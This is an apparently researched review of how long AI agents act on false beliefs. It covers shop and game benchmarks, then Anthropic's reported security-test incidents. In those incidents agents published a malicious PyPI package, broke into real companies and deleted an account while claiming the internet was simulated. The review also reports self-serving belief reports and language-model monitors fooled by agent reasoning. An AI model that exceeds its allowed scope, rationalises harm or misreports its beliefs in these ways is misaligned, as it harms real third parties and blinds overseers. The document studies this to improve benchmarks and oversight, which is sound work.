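| Gemini 2.0 Flash | The business has failed | A delivery email sent after its attempt to stock the machine | The agent noticed the email's date | About 836 messages |
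| Claude 3.5 Haiku | The supplier took the money and sent nothing | The goods were in storage | Nothing in the published excerpts | 124 simulated days, by the agent's own count |
| o3-mini | It is moving the simulation to the next day | It was only writing that it would, and no new day came | Nothing before the run ended | About 1,300 messages |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | It is almost out of money | It had about half its starting balance | Not recorded | Unknown |

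The Sonnet agent was searching for emergency contacts by message 190, and at message 245 it announced that the business was closing. It also wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the run, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. The agent could have concluded that the business was still open when the simulation kept charging $2 a day, but it reported the fee to the FBI as theft. The last message, number 1,076, was empty.

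These message counts include the harness's prompts to continue, so the agent wrote perhaps half of the messages. The counts also don't measure simulated time, because the clock moves only when the agent uses a tool. The whole Sonnet run covered about 18 simulated days, and the hundreds of messages in which the agent refused to act may have taken almost no simulated time.

The best-documented recovery is Gemini 2.0 Flash's. The agent declared failure at message 245, and by message 1,002 it was writing a story about itself as a despairing machine. In the story, at message 1,081, it reread an email it had seen before and noticed the date. It then had the vending machine restocked and made some sales. Because the agent had already seen the email, much of the delay in recognizing its mistake probably came after the first evidence against its belief, though the published excerpts don't show when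 the email first appeared.

The Haiku agent checked its storage once, before the goods arrived. It then wrote to the supplier every day, shortening its deadlines from 30 days to one second and demanding $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. The paper prints one of these emails twice with different message numbers, 1,081 and 1,460, so it is unclear when in the run the agent sent it.

Backlund and Petersson write that derailed runs rarely recovered, but they don't count how many derailed or how many of those recovered. The excerpts give durations for a few chosen runs but no recovery rate.

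### Did the agents fail because their memory was full?

To test whether a growing context explained why models stopped selling, Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model's 30,000-token memory filled up with the average day it stopped selling. The correlation across nine models was only 0.167, so they concluded that a growing context couldn't be the whole explanation.

However, the low correlation depends on a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but filled its memory only on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. That doesn't prove that a full memory caused the failures, because a model that does little each day will take more days both to fill its memory and to stop selling.

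Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled. A full memory was therefore neither necessary for a collapse nor enough to cause one quickly. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a larger memory. But these comparisons don't test whether the evidence against a false belief had already dropped out of memory.

### Newer shop simulations

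Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. This makes it a harder test of whether an agent checks what it has been told. Andon Labs, which made both versions, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, and even the top models earn only a small fraction of that, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

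*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) describes a version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, which isn't comparable with the $63,000 estimate because the agents were competing for customers. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, so an agent in this version can also form a false belief by trusting a competitor.

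Newer models can evidently keep a simulated business going for a year, but a final balance, like a pass or fail score, doesn't show how long they held any particular false belief. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, reports results by site and type of work, which would help locate an error but not measure how long it lasted.

### The shopkeeper that claimed to be a person

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs also had an agent run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked over Slack with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop.

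On the afternoon of 31 March, the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. Nobody by that name worked there. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon, to sign its contract. On the morning of 1 April, it told customers it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

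Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or make deliveries. The agent then tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Eventually it noticed that the date was April Fools' Day. Its notes described a meeting with security in which it was told that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a person. This meeting never took place. The agent gave employees this explanation and stopped claiming to be a person.

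Anthropic doesn't say what hour the episode ended. If it began between noon and 6 p.m. on 31 March and ended between 6 a.m. and midnight on 1 April, it lasted between 12 and 36 hours. The claim to be a person began overnight, so it lasted a day at most. The belief in Sarah can't be timed even roughly, because Anthropic doesn't mention the agent withdrawing it.

### Replacing one false belief with another

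Whether the agent recovered depends on the belief. It stopped claiming to be a person, said that the claim had been false, and went back to running the shop. This meets the definitions of recognition and recovery for that belief, provided that no promised delivery or other effect still needed correcting.

The agent gave up its old false belief because it had acquired a new one, that security had told it about a prank, so the new belief began before the old one ended. Anthropic reports no correction of the new belief, so its duration is censored. The most accurate record would therefore contain one corrected error and one new, uncorrected error, rather than only a return to normal.

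The agent no longer promised impossible deliveries, but its new belief could still do harm, because a false explanation can stop an agent from looking for the real cause. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how the agent got out of it. It notes that parts of the setup were misleading, since the agent had been told it was using email when it was using Slack. The date also happened to provide a convenient explanation, and the episode might have lasted longer in another week.

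The shop's other errors are even harder to date. The agent told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up, but Anthropic says only that this went on "for a time". When an employee questioned a discount for Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Although this was more a return to a bad policy than a false belief, someone who stopped watching after the announcement would have recorded a lasting correction.

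### What the second phase changed

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a longer trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent got a system for tracking customers and orders, better web search, and a way to see what it had paid for each item. The researchers also prompted it to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering new product requests. Anthropic counts these required checks among the most effective changes. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

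However, the researchers changed the models, tools and prompts together, so it's unclear how much the checks contributed to the shop's improvement. Anthropic doesn't report how long false beliefs lasted in either phase.

Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic observes that the executive shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots, since both ran on the same model. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, both agents were ready to go ahead without checking whether it was legal. The executive cancelled the plan after another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

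In another case, employees persuaded the shopkeeper that a vote to name the executive agent had made a colleague called Mihir the actual chief executive. The people running the project had to take back control. Anthropic gives no times for either case, and people ended the error in both.

### Context poisoning in Pokémon

The developer Joel Zhang built a harness in which Gemini models play the video game *Pokémon Blue*. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the models, describes one false belief that recurred during play. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the road until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In later remakes, the guard wants a special item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced several times that it needed the Tea, and spent "many, many hours" looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

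The belief probably came from text about the remakes in the model's training data. The report doesn't record when in the run the belief began or what the agent had seen when it finally gave up. PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokemon* reports that the first full playthrough took 813 hours. The search for the Tea took an unknown share of that time, spread over several episodes, and the best estimate is "hours".

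The report calls it context poisoning when false information about the game gets into many parts of the agent's context, such as its goals and summaries. Zhang's harness kept a list of goals, summarised the action history every 100 turns, and compressed the summaries again every 1,000. A false goal could therefore outlast the events that had suggested it, much like the false claims in written memory that Choi and colleagues tracked. To remove it, the agent had to correct it everywhere it appeared, which the report says could take a very long time.

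A second copy of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns, partly to point out hallucinations. The report lists this reviewer as one source of the agent's fixations. The reviewer read the same context as the player, so it had no obvious basis for detecting false claims there.

For the second playthrough, Zhang told the model to act like a new player and disregard what it knew about the game. This avoided several false beliefs from other versions, but the report suggests it may also have kept the model from using correct knowledge. The second playthrough took 406.5 hours. Zhang had also made other changes, so the new prompt may explain only part of the reduction in time.

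An agent can be stuck for a long time without relying on a false belief. In one playthrough, the agent was trapped on a road for four hours because the harness sent button presses too slowly for it to escape. It tried many methods before it thought of flying to another town, but the report mentions no false claim that it relied on during that time.

### How newer models play

Zhang later ran Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro side by side on *Pokémon Crystal* and described the race in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory*, Gemini 3 Pro had collected all 16 badges and beaten the game's hidden final opponent when Gemini 2.5 Pro had four badges. Estimates put Gemini 3 Pro at two to eight times as fast.

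That is strong evidence of better play, but it comes from one race and doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer false beliefs, quicker correction or better planning. Comparisons between models in different harnesses are even less reliable. *Research Notes*, an account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on *Pokémon Red*, stresses that results depend heavily on the harness and its tools.

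Claude models have also improved at Pokémon, but *on getting unstuck*, a 2026 essay on their attempts, reports that they still got stuck a lot and that wrong assumptions were a common element. The essay doesn't measure how long each assumption lasted.

### Shops and a café in 2026

One possible false belief from 2026 may have lasted for weeks. An agent named Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Months later, one worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs then had Luna look up the policy, and Luna dismissed the worker.

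At five shifts a week, 23 shifts take more than four weeks, but nobody has published the date on which Luna lost track of the policy. It's also uncertain whether this was a false belief, because Luna may have failed to think of the policy without ever stating or assuming that there wasn't one. The policy still existed, so Luna needed to retrieve it, but did so only after people intervened.

The same agent corrected another error within minutes. Before the shop opened, Luna told NBC News on the phone that it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, and explained why the tea suited the shop. According to Claw Times, which relays the NBC report, Luna emailed minutes later to say that the shop didn't sell tea and that it had made up the detail. It isn't clear what prompted the email.

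At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, an agent named Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week, although the café had no stove. When the staff told Mona they couldn't cook the eggs, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026) quotes this from Andon Labs' account, which doesn't give the time between the order and either correction. As in Project Vend, the agent gave up one false belief and adopted another, but here the staff corrected the second one too.

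### Why the cases give no rate

Two documented cases show that an agent can act on false beliefs for hours. Claudius did so for at least half a day in a working shop, even after people had contradicted it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro pursued an item that didn't exist for many hours. A one-hour time limit would have cut off both episodes.

The published accounts don't show how often such episodes happen. Anthropic and Andon Labs described the strangest things they saw, and nobody has published a full count of the agents' errors that includes the ones the agents fixed at the next step. Many of Project Vend's customers were also trying to make the agent misbehave, which most shops' customers don't do.

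Long errors are also easier to notice. Suppose half of an agent's errors last one hour and the other half last nine, so the average is five. If someone checks at random moments and finds the agent in error, it will be a nine-hour error 90 percent of the time, because those errors make up 90 percent of the total time in error. The errors this person finds will last 8.2 hours on average. Viewers of a game, or employees passing an office shop, would overestimate durations in the same way, even if they reported everything they saw.

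## Agents that took the real internet for a simulation

Accounts of agents in shops and games rarely record when a false belief began. Anthropic has published more exact timelines for four incidents in which agents built on its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The agents were told they had no internet access, and they treated the real systems they found online as part of the exercise. For three of the incidents, Anthropic also ran experiments starting from points in the logs to find out why the beliefs persisted.

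### The four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth and examines the first three in detail. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional target and find a secret piece of information called the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, the agents could reach the internet. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the agents were allowed to attack.

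An agent built on Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet at action 30. It soon decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and succeeded around action 1400. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the agent used what it learned from one of them to enter a security company's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

The second agent ran on an unreleased research model. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the agent ended up on the internet while looking for it. In actions 597 to 628, it tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then took nearby machines for other contestants' targets and broke into one. At action 1238, it recognised a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it.

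In the third incident, a real company had almost the same name as the fictional target. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company in four runs. They recognised that its systems were real but continued. In the most aggressive run, the agent deleted a user's account.

The fourth agent, built on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but a fault in the harness prevented this. It tried seven more times, and in the meantime it broke into another organisation's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise.

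The July account followed a search of 141,006 runs. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, but found no other case as serious. Because these four cases are the worst found, they show how long such a belief can last but can't be used to estimate how long one usually lasts.

### When the beliefs began and ended

| Agent | False belief | Onset | Recognition | Duration |
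|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet it has reached is simulated | Action 30 at the earliest | None that lasted | At least 1,851 actions |
| Research model | The internet is a sealed replica | By action 628 | Action 1238 | About 610 actions to recognition |
| Opus 4.7, one run | The real company is part of the exercise | About action 1816 | None before the run ended at 2074 | At least 250 actions |
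| Opus 4.6, early version | The machines it attacks belong to the exercise | Not published | None recorded | Unknown |

The Mythos 5 agent's belief that it was in a simulation was true at first, because the fictional company's network was simulated. The belief became false when the agent reached the internet, just as planted changes in EnvOS made true beliefs out of date. The run timed out at action 1881 while the agent still held the belief, so the belief's duration is censored. The runs in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so if the agent's actions were evenly spaced, it held the false belief for nearly ten hours or longer.

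The agent once came close to realising that it was on the real internet. At action 81 it remarked that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82 it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation after all. It decided this because it didn't recognise the genuine authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates, and because the systems showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

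This is better described as one long, uncorrected error than as two, because the agent never said that it had been wrong and did nothing about the error. Counting action 81 as a correction would give two errors under ReInBench's rule for returning errors, one of 51 actions and a new one of at least 1,799.

Almost all of the research model's delay came between finding evidence and recognizing what it meant. At action 613, before it reached its conclusion, it had already found that a certificate matched the genuine one. Its recovery was also incomplete. The agent stopped attacking the company, but Anthropic doesn't describe it undoing what it had done. When researchers questioned copies of the run, those from just after action 1238 always said that the targets were real, but some later copies said so only 10 to 30 percent of the time, so the old belief may have been coming back.

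Mythos 5 took about 1,365 actions between reaching the internet and the start of the period in which it published the package. Even if it had needed a thousand actions to correct itself, it could still have prevented most of the harm.

### The same evidence inside and outside the run

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet by showing each tool result from the run to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the agent had clearly described new evidence that way in only three cases, or about 1 percent. It had treated 72 percent of the results as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27 percent.

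The copies had to answer a question that the agent could ignore, but this difference explains little of the gap. Even among the results on which the agent took a position, it called fewer than 2 percent real.

The research model showed a smaller gap while it was investigating the question. Separate copies judged 66 percent of the evidence to be real, while the model in the run judged 31 percent to be real. When Anthropic replayed that period, the model concluded 75 percent of the time that it was in a simulation, so the original conclusion wasn't a rare accident.

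Some difference between the two settings is reasonable, because the agents had read a prompt saying that they had no internet access and the copies had not. But a few observations can be enough to outweigh that prompt. Suppose it makes an agent 99 percent sure that it is in a simulation, and each new observation is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After two independent observations the chances are about even, and after three the agent should be 91 percent sure that the internet is real.

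However, the observations may not be independent. A very good replica would explain all the realistic details at once, and security exercises often include such details. Some of what the research model saw did look odd, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast. These points are a fair defence of starting out with the wrong belief, but a weaker defence of Mythos 5, which never tested the question systematically and treated the current year as a sign of fakery.

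### Answers that moved away from the truth

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked copies of the agent whether their actions might affect real systems. These are the approximate shares of answers that acknowledged the possibility:

| Part of the run | Acknowledged a possible real effect |
|---|---|
| Shortly after the decision to publish the package | 88% at the peak |
| Until about action 170 | 60% |
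| Action 250 to the first compaction, near action 870 | 5 to 25% |
| Between the two compactions, including publication | Near 0% |
| After the second compaction, near action 1690 | 40%, then about 30% |

The agent was thus most willing to admit a risk when it made the plan and least willing when it carried the plan out. By then it had received more evidence, but it had also written many more steps that assumed a simulation.

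Acknowledgements almost disappeared after the first compaction and partly returned after the second. Anthropic doesn't establish why the two had opposite effects.

The agent also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read (27 percent of cases, compared with 13 percent otherwise). When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases it took the admission back and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent. In one exchange, the agent put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent, then lowered this to 1 or 2 percent when asked to justify continuing.

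That change was convenient, and no new evidence supported it. It also means that asking an agent once can't reliably establish when a belief ended, because the agent may answer differently if asked again moments later.

### When a changed belief didn't change the action

If the false belief was driving the attack, evidence against it should have made the attack less likely. Anthropic tested this with replays from action 67, when Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. The researchers edited the preceding tool result to include signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the agent said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the agent still acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in about 45 percent of replays.

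Telling the agent directly worked better. When the agent read in a tool result that the host was on the public internet and was not a replica, it never published the package by the original route, but in 22 percent of these replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

These results suggest that a partial correction would not have been enough. Mythos 5 seemed to treat any remaining chance of a simulation as permission to continue. A cautious agent would stop if there were even a modest chance that it was attacking a real company. Anthropic calls this second problem recklessness, and an agent could be reckless even if it estimated the chances accurately.

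The belief that mattered for Opus 4.7 was that it had permission. In 89 percent of probes during the attack, it said the company was real, and in 75 percent it said it had authorisation. Its usual explanation was that the organisers had made an arrangement with a real company. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live systems, the agent conceded every time that it did not cover them.

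The replays confirmed that permission was the important belief:

| What the researchers added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23%, mostly just reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The registration record did not correct any false belief, since the agent already knew the company was real. A study that measured only how long the agent took to recognize this would record a short time and miss the error that led to the attack.

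### A reminder that soon lost its effect

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 continued partly because it had already been doing so. To test this, the researchers inserted a user message into the log near points where the agent had done harm. The message limited the scope to the hosts, services and accounts named in the task, and told the agent to leave all other systems alone.

| Turns between the reminder and the replay | Replays in which the agent stopped |
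|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. The effect fits the evidence that agents become committed to earlier plans, and it shows unusually clearly how little further activity can be enough to override an instruction.

The fall from 90 to 40 percent doesn't show how quickly a reminder would lose its effect in a live run. The researchers inserted the reminder into an existing log, before turns the agent had written without seeing it, so in the replay the agent appears to have read the reminder and ignored it. In a live run, about nine agents in ten would stop at once and never write those turns. The lower figures therefore describe an agent that has already continued after a reminder, and such an agent may be harder to stop.

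In either case, a harness should repeat its instruction about scope just before each risky action. The result doesn't show how well a scope rule in the original prompt would have worked, since none of these agents had one.

### How long until the agent stops?

In July, Anthropic presented the research model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. For its September assessment, Anthropic replayed the run many times from action 1238, where the agent had recognised the company, and let each replay continue for up to ten actions. The agent stopped in only 5.5 percent of the replays.

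If each further window of ten actions gave the same independent chance, the share of replays still attacking after k windows would be

S(k) = (1 − 0.055)ᵏ

The share of agents still attacking would fall to one half after log 0.5 / log 0.945, or about 12.3 windows, which makes the median wait about 123 actions. The mean would be about 182 actions, and 57 percent of agents would still be attacking after 100.

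Anthropic warns that the decisions may not be independent. Once an agent has explained away the company's name, the explanation stays in its context and may make the agent more likely to continue at the next decision. In the extreme case, 5.5 percent of agents would stop almost immediately and the others never would, so there would be no median. Anthropic doesn't know which description is closer to the truth.

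The starting point also matters. The researchers began at the moment when the agent had in fact stopped, with a real company's name in view. By then, it had gone through 61 windows of ten actions since concluding that it was in a replica. If its chance of stopping had been a constant 5.5 percent per window, it would have got that far without stopping only about 3 percent of the time. The chance was probably lower earlier in the run, and it could fall again once the name was no longer recent or rise with new evidence.

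The decision did depend on whether the agent thought its target was real. The agent never stood down when researchers replaced the company with a fictitious one, or when they began its reasoning with a statement that the internet was simulated. It stood down every time when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, though this mostly shows what the agent does once it is given that conclusion.

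The agent was much more likely to stop when it was given a way to end the task. In one test, the instructions said that it could do so without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. The agent then gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40 percent of them. Without that option, when every test plainly showed that the internet was real, the agent never attacked the systems it had found, but it always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. The agent built on Opus 4.6 had been inclined to stop from the start, and a working way to end the task might have prevented that incident.

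### Did the agents believe what they said?

In July, Anthropic wrote that the agents had believed, arguably with good reason, that they were in a simulation. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. In September it withdrew this judgment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' own statements. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the faulty setup.

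It is still plausible that the errors began as honest mistakes. The prompts were false, and the exercises did contain simulated companies. The research model used about 50,000 tokens examining the question, and outside its periods of doubt it consistently told questioners that its targets weren't real.

The agents' mistakes mostly favoured continuing, whereas honest mistakes should fall in both directions. The agents also read the same evidence differently once they had a task to finish. Both patterns are what biased reasoning would produce. The research model partly or fully admitted the bias in every follow-up answer, but the question had pointed the bias out, which may have encouraged agreement.

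Mythos 5 may also have stated a belief it didn't hold. Its answers contradicted each other, it was more candid in private notes, and signs that the internet was real changed its words more than its actions. Anthropic looked for further evidence with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The agent referred to its environment as simulated at 234 actions, and at 44 of these (19 percent) the translation contained a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can make things up. Anthropic found no sign that the agent was knowingly dishonest in its reasoning.

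The blunt statement that stopped the original plan doesn't show whether the agent sincerely believed it was in a simulation. A sincere agent would stop because it had learned something new, and an agent using the simulation as an excuse would stop because the excuse no longer worked. Biased reasoning is the best-supported explanation for both Mythos 5 and the research model. The evidence that Mythos 5 was also insincere is suggestive but much weaker.

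If Mythos 5 believed its claim, its false belief lasted at least 1,851 actions. If it didn't, that count measures only how long it kept making the claim, and correcting the claim might not have stopped the attack.

The UK AI Security Institute studied a separate incident with the same model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated replays, the model kept attacking a software maintainer even after 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the exercise. Yet when asked, it usually said that the attacks would harm a real person.

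Anthropic has also given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate its four incidents, but METR had published no findings from that investigation by early December 2026. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own August risk report, so it doesn't independently test the account of the incidents.

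### Training, newer models and monitors

Models do much of their training in simulated environments, where they are usually right to conclude that nothing is real. Anthropic suggests that this may make them lean towards that conclusion whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the environment was simulated. This behaviour became less common during training, and Anthropic found no single cause of the bias.

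Training can reduce biased reasoning. Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from the middle of its training and continued training it with more tasks that teach a model to respect limits, for instance by rewarding it for accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, that version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left out early versions of such tasks partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and it now considers leaving them out a mistake.

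Newer models did better in only some of the replays. In replays that started where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23 percent of the time, Mythos 5.1 85 percent of the time and Opus 5 every time. But Opus 5 almost always proceeded in replays that started where the research model had begun to attack neighbouring machines. At action 1238, Mythos 5.1 had the best result of any model, stopping within ten actions in about 14 percent of replays. These models were continuing another model's history, so the figures don't measure how often they would get into such a situation themselves.

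In new, fully simulated exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the agent had said that at least part of the situation was fake. Because that was true in these exercises, the test can't show whether the newer models would recognise the real internet sooner.

An agent's false belief can also mislead whoever is supervising it. Anthropic used one of its language model monitors to review the incident logs. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the agent's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and results, it flagged about 50 percent. But hiding the reasoning doesn't always help. In the research model's run, the monitor raised an alarm only because the agent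 had noticed the harm and said so. It flagged nothing when given only the actions and results.

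## How to design a benchmark for time to correction

A benchmark can set in advance when an agent's false belief begins and what evidence reaches the agent, by giving it misleading information at one known point in a run and evidence against that information at another. Anthropic had to work out both afterwards for its agents.

Suppose an agent is buying equipment for a school's classrooms. A supplier's table lists ceiling bracket B-40 as fitting the school's projectors, but the table is out of date and the projectors need B-42. The agent adds B-40 to its order and continues with the other purchases. To time the correction, a benchmark designer has to decide where errors come from, when the clock starts and stops, and how to tell what the agent believes.

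### Where the error comes from

Natural errors are the most realistic, but someone has to find each one and mark when it starts and ends. Duan and colleagues could time only 600 of the 659 desktop errors that agents corrected, because the other 59 had no clear start or end.

Replaying natural errors in takeover tests keeps the starting point constant, but it takes considerable work and computing. Hu and colleagues needed ten graduate researchers to audit their 619 failures. They also had to switch off automatic updates and notifications so that the same actions would always lead to the same state. The benchmark and its training set together cost about $20,000 in model fees and used up to 256 graphics processors. A sample of failures also leaves out the errors that agents corrected themselves.

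Planting an error makes it easiest to tell when the false belief began, but an agent may treat a false sentence inserted into its history differently from a conclusion it reached itself. The best compromise is to plant the cause and let the agent form the belief, as in the outdated table example. Some agents will check the table against the projector's manual and never form the false belief, and the benchmark should count them separately. Replaying a smaller set of natural errors can then show whether agents rank in the same order as on the planted ones.

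The error also has to affect the agent's score. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), which tests agents in changing environments, designs each correction so that a solution based on the old information fails the final scoring. Otherwise, an agent could pass without using the correction.

### When the clock starts

Suppose two agents replace the bracket five steps after opening the manual, but one opens it 10 steps after onset and the other 60 steps after. Both take five steps if timing starts at the first contrary evidence, but they take 15 and 65 steps if it starts at onset. The second agent had much longer to order the wrong part.

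The benchmark should measure time to correction from when the agent forms the false belief, and also record when it first encounters contrary evidence. If timing starts only at the evidence, an agent that never opens the manual contradicting its belief may never be timed, so it drops out of the data even though its error lasts longest. Timing only from the start of the belief is a smaller problem, but it can make an agent look slow when nothing it was likely to read contradicted the belief.

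To record the evidence, the designers have to list everything in the environment that contradicts the false belief, and a program has to check when each item enters the agent's context and whether compaction later removes it.

### How the evidence arrives

The simplest schedule is a single clear notice. *AGIBenchmark* attaches one to the result of a chosen tool call, stating what has changed and where to read the current version. In most of its tasks, the notice usually arrives before the agent has acted on the old information, so these tasks test whether the agent accepts a correction but not whether it can undo its work. In the software tasks, the notice arrives after the agent first changes a file, and a benchmark for correction time needs this later timing.

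A single notice also can't show how much evidence an agent needs. In Anthropic's replays, suggestive signs changed what Mythos 5 said about its target but not what it did, while one blunt statement stopped its original plan. A benchmark could reveal this difference by presenting weak signs before a decisive one, for example weak signs 10, 20 and 30 steps after onset and the decisive one after 40. Counting from onset gives every agent the same schedule, however quickly it reaches the brackets.

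Designers can set the strength of the weak signs. Suppose each sign appears in 90 percent of runs where the bracket is wrong and 30 percent of runs where it is right, which makes it three times as likely when the belief is false. An agent that starts 95 percent sure of the bracket should put the chance of an error at 14 percent after one sign, 32 percent after two and 59 percent after three. By the second sign it has a good reason to open the manual. The manual should be available throughout the run so that a careful agent can correct itself early.

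### When the clock stops

An agent's first admission of a mistake is too early to stop timing, because the agent may return to the false belief. Mythos 5, for example, remarked that it seemed to be on the real internet, then dismissed the idea one action later. *Belief Memory* (2026), a study of how agents store uncertain information, uses a stricter rule for memory. It counts the updates needed before the correct conclusion ranks above the false one, and stays there, when the agent searches its memory.

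A statement of intent isn't enough to show correction either. Anthropic asked the research model involved in its incidents whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it would not proceed against real targets, but in 210 of those 225 it continued the task anyway, usually by arguing that the targets were simulated or by narrowing its scope.

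The clock should stop when the task reaches a correct state and stays there. In the bracket example, no open order may contain B-40, the order must include enough brackets that fit, and both conditions must hold for the next 20 steps. The correction time is the first step of that period. Designers should write this criterion before any run begins and have a program check it.

The criterion for correction should also cover the agent's notes and scripts. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents explored a simulated island for 30 hours and kept notes in memory files. Some then did worse on new tasks than agents that had never seen the island. One had written that it had to build towers by throwing blocks rather than placing them, and it built taller towers after researchers deleted that claim.

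If a benchmark uses a holding period, evaluators can't confirm a correction made just before the step limit, so the limit has to leave enough steps for the holding period to finish. If the agent completes the task during the holding period, evaluators can use the final state to decide whether the correction counts.

### Reading what the agent believes

The agent's actions are the best basis for deciding when to stop the clock, but they don't always show whether it has corrected its belief. The agent may buy chairs for fifty steps without doing anything that depends on the bracket. It may also switch to B-42 because it is cheaper, without realising that B-40 doesn't fit.

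The agent's written reasoning fills some of these gaps without extra work, but it is incomplete. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hints about a user's preferences, such as political views. When an answer followed the hint, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned a decision to follow it. All 15 models mentioned it less often when the hint came from a tool than from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also mentioned it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw documents. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

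An agent usually receives evidence against its belief through a tool and in raw form, which was the least favourable combination for most of these models. The study was about preferences rather than facts, but it suggests that an agent may often change course without writing down why.

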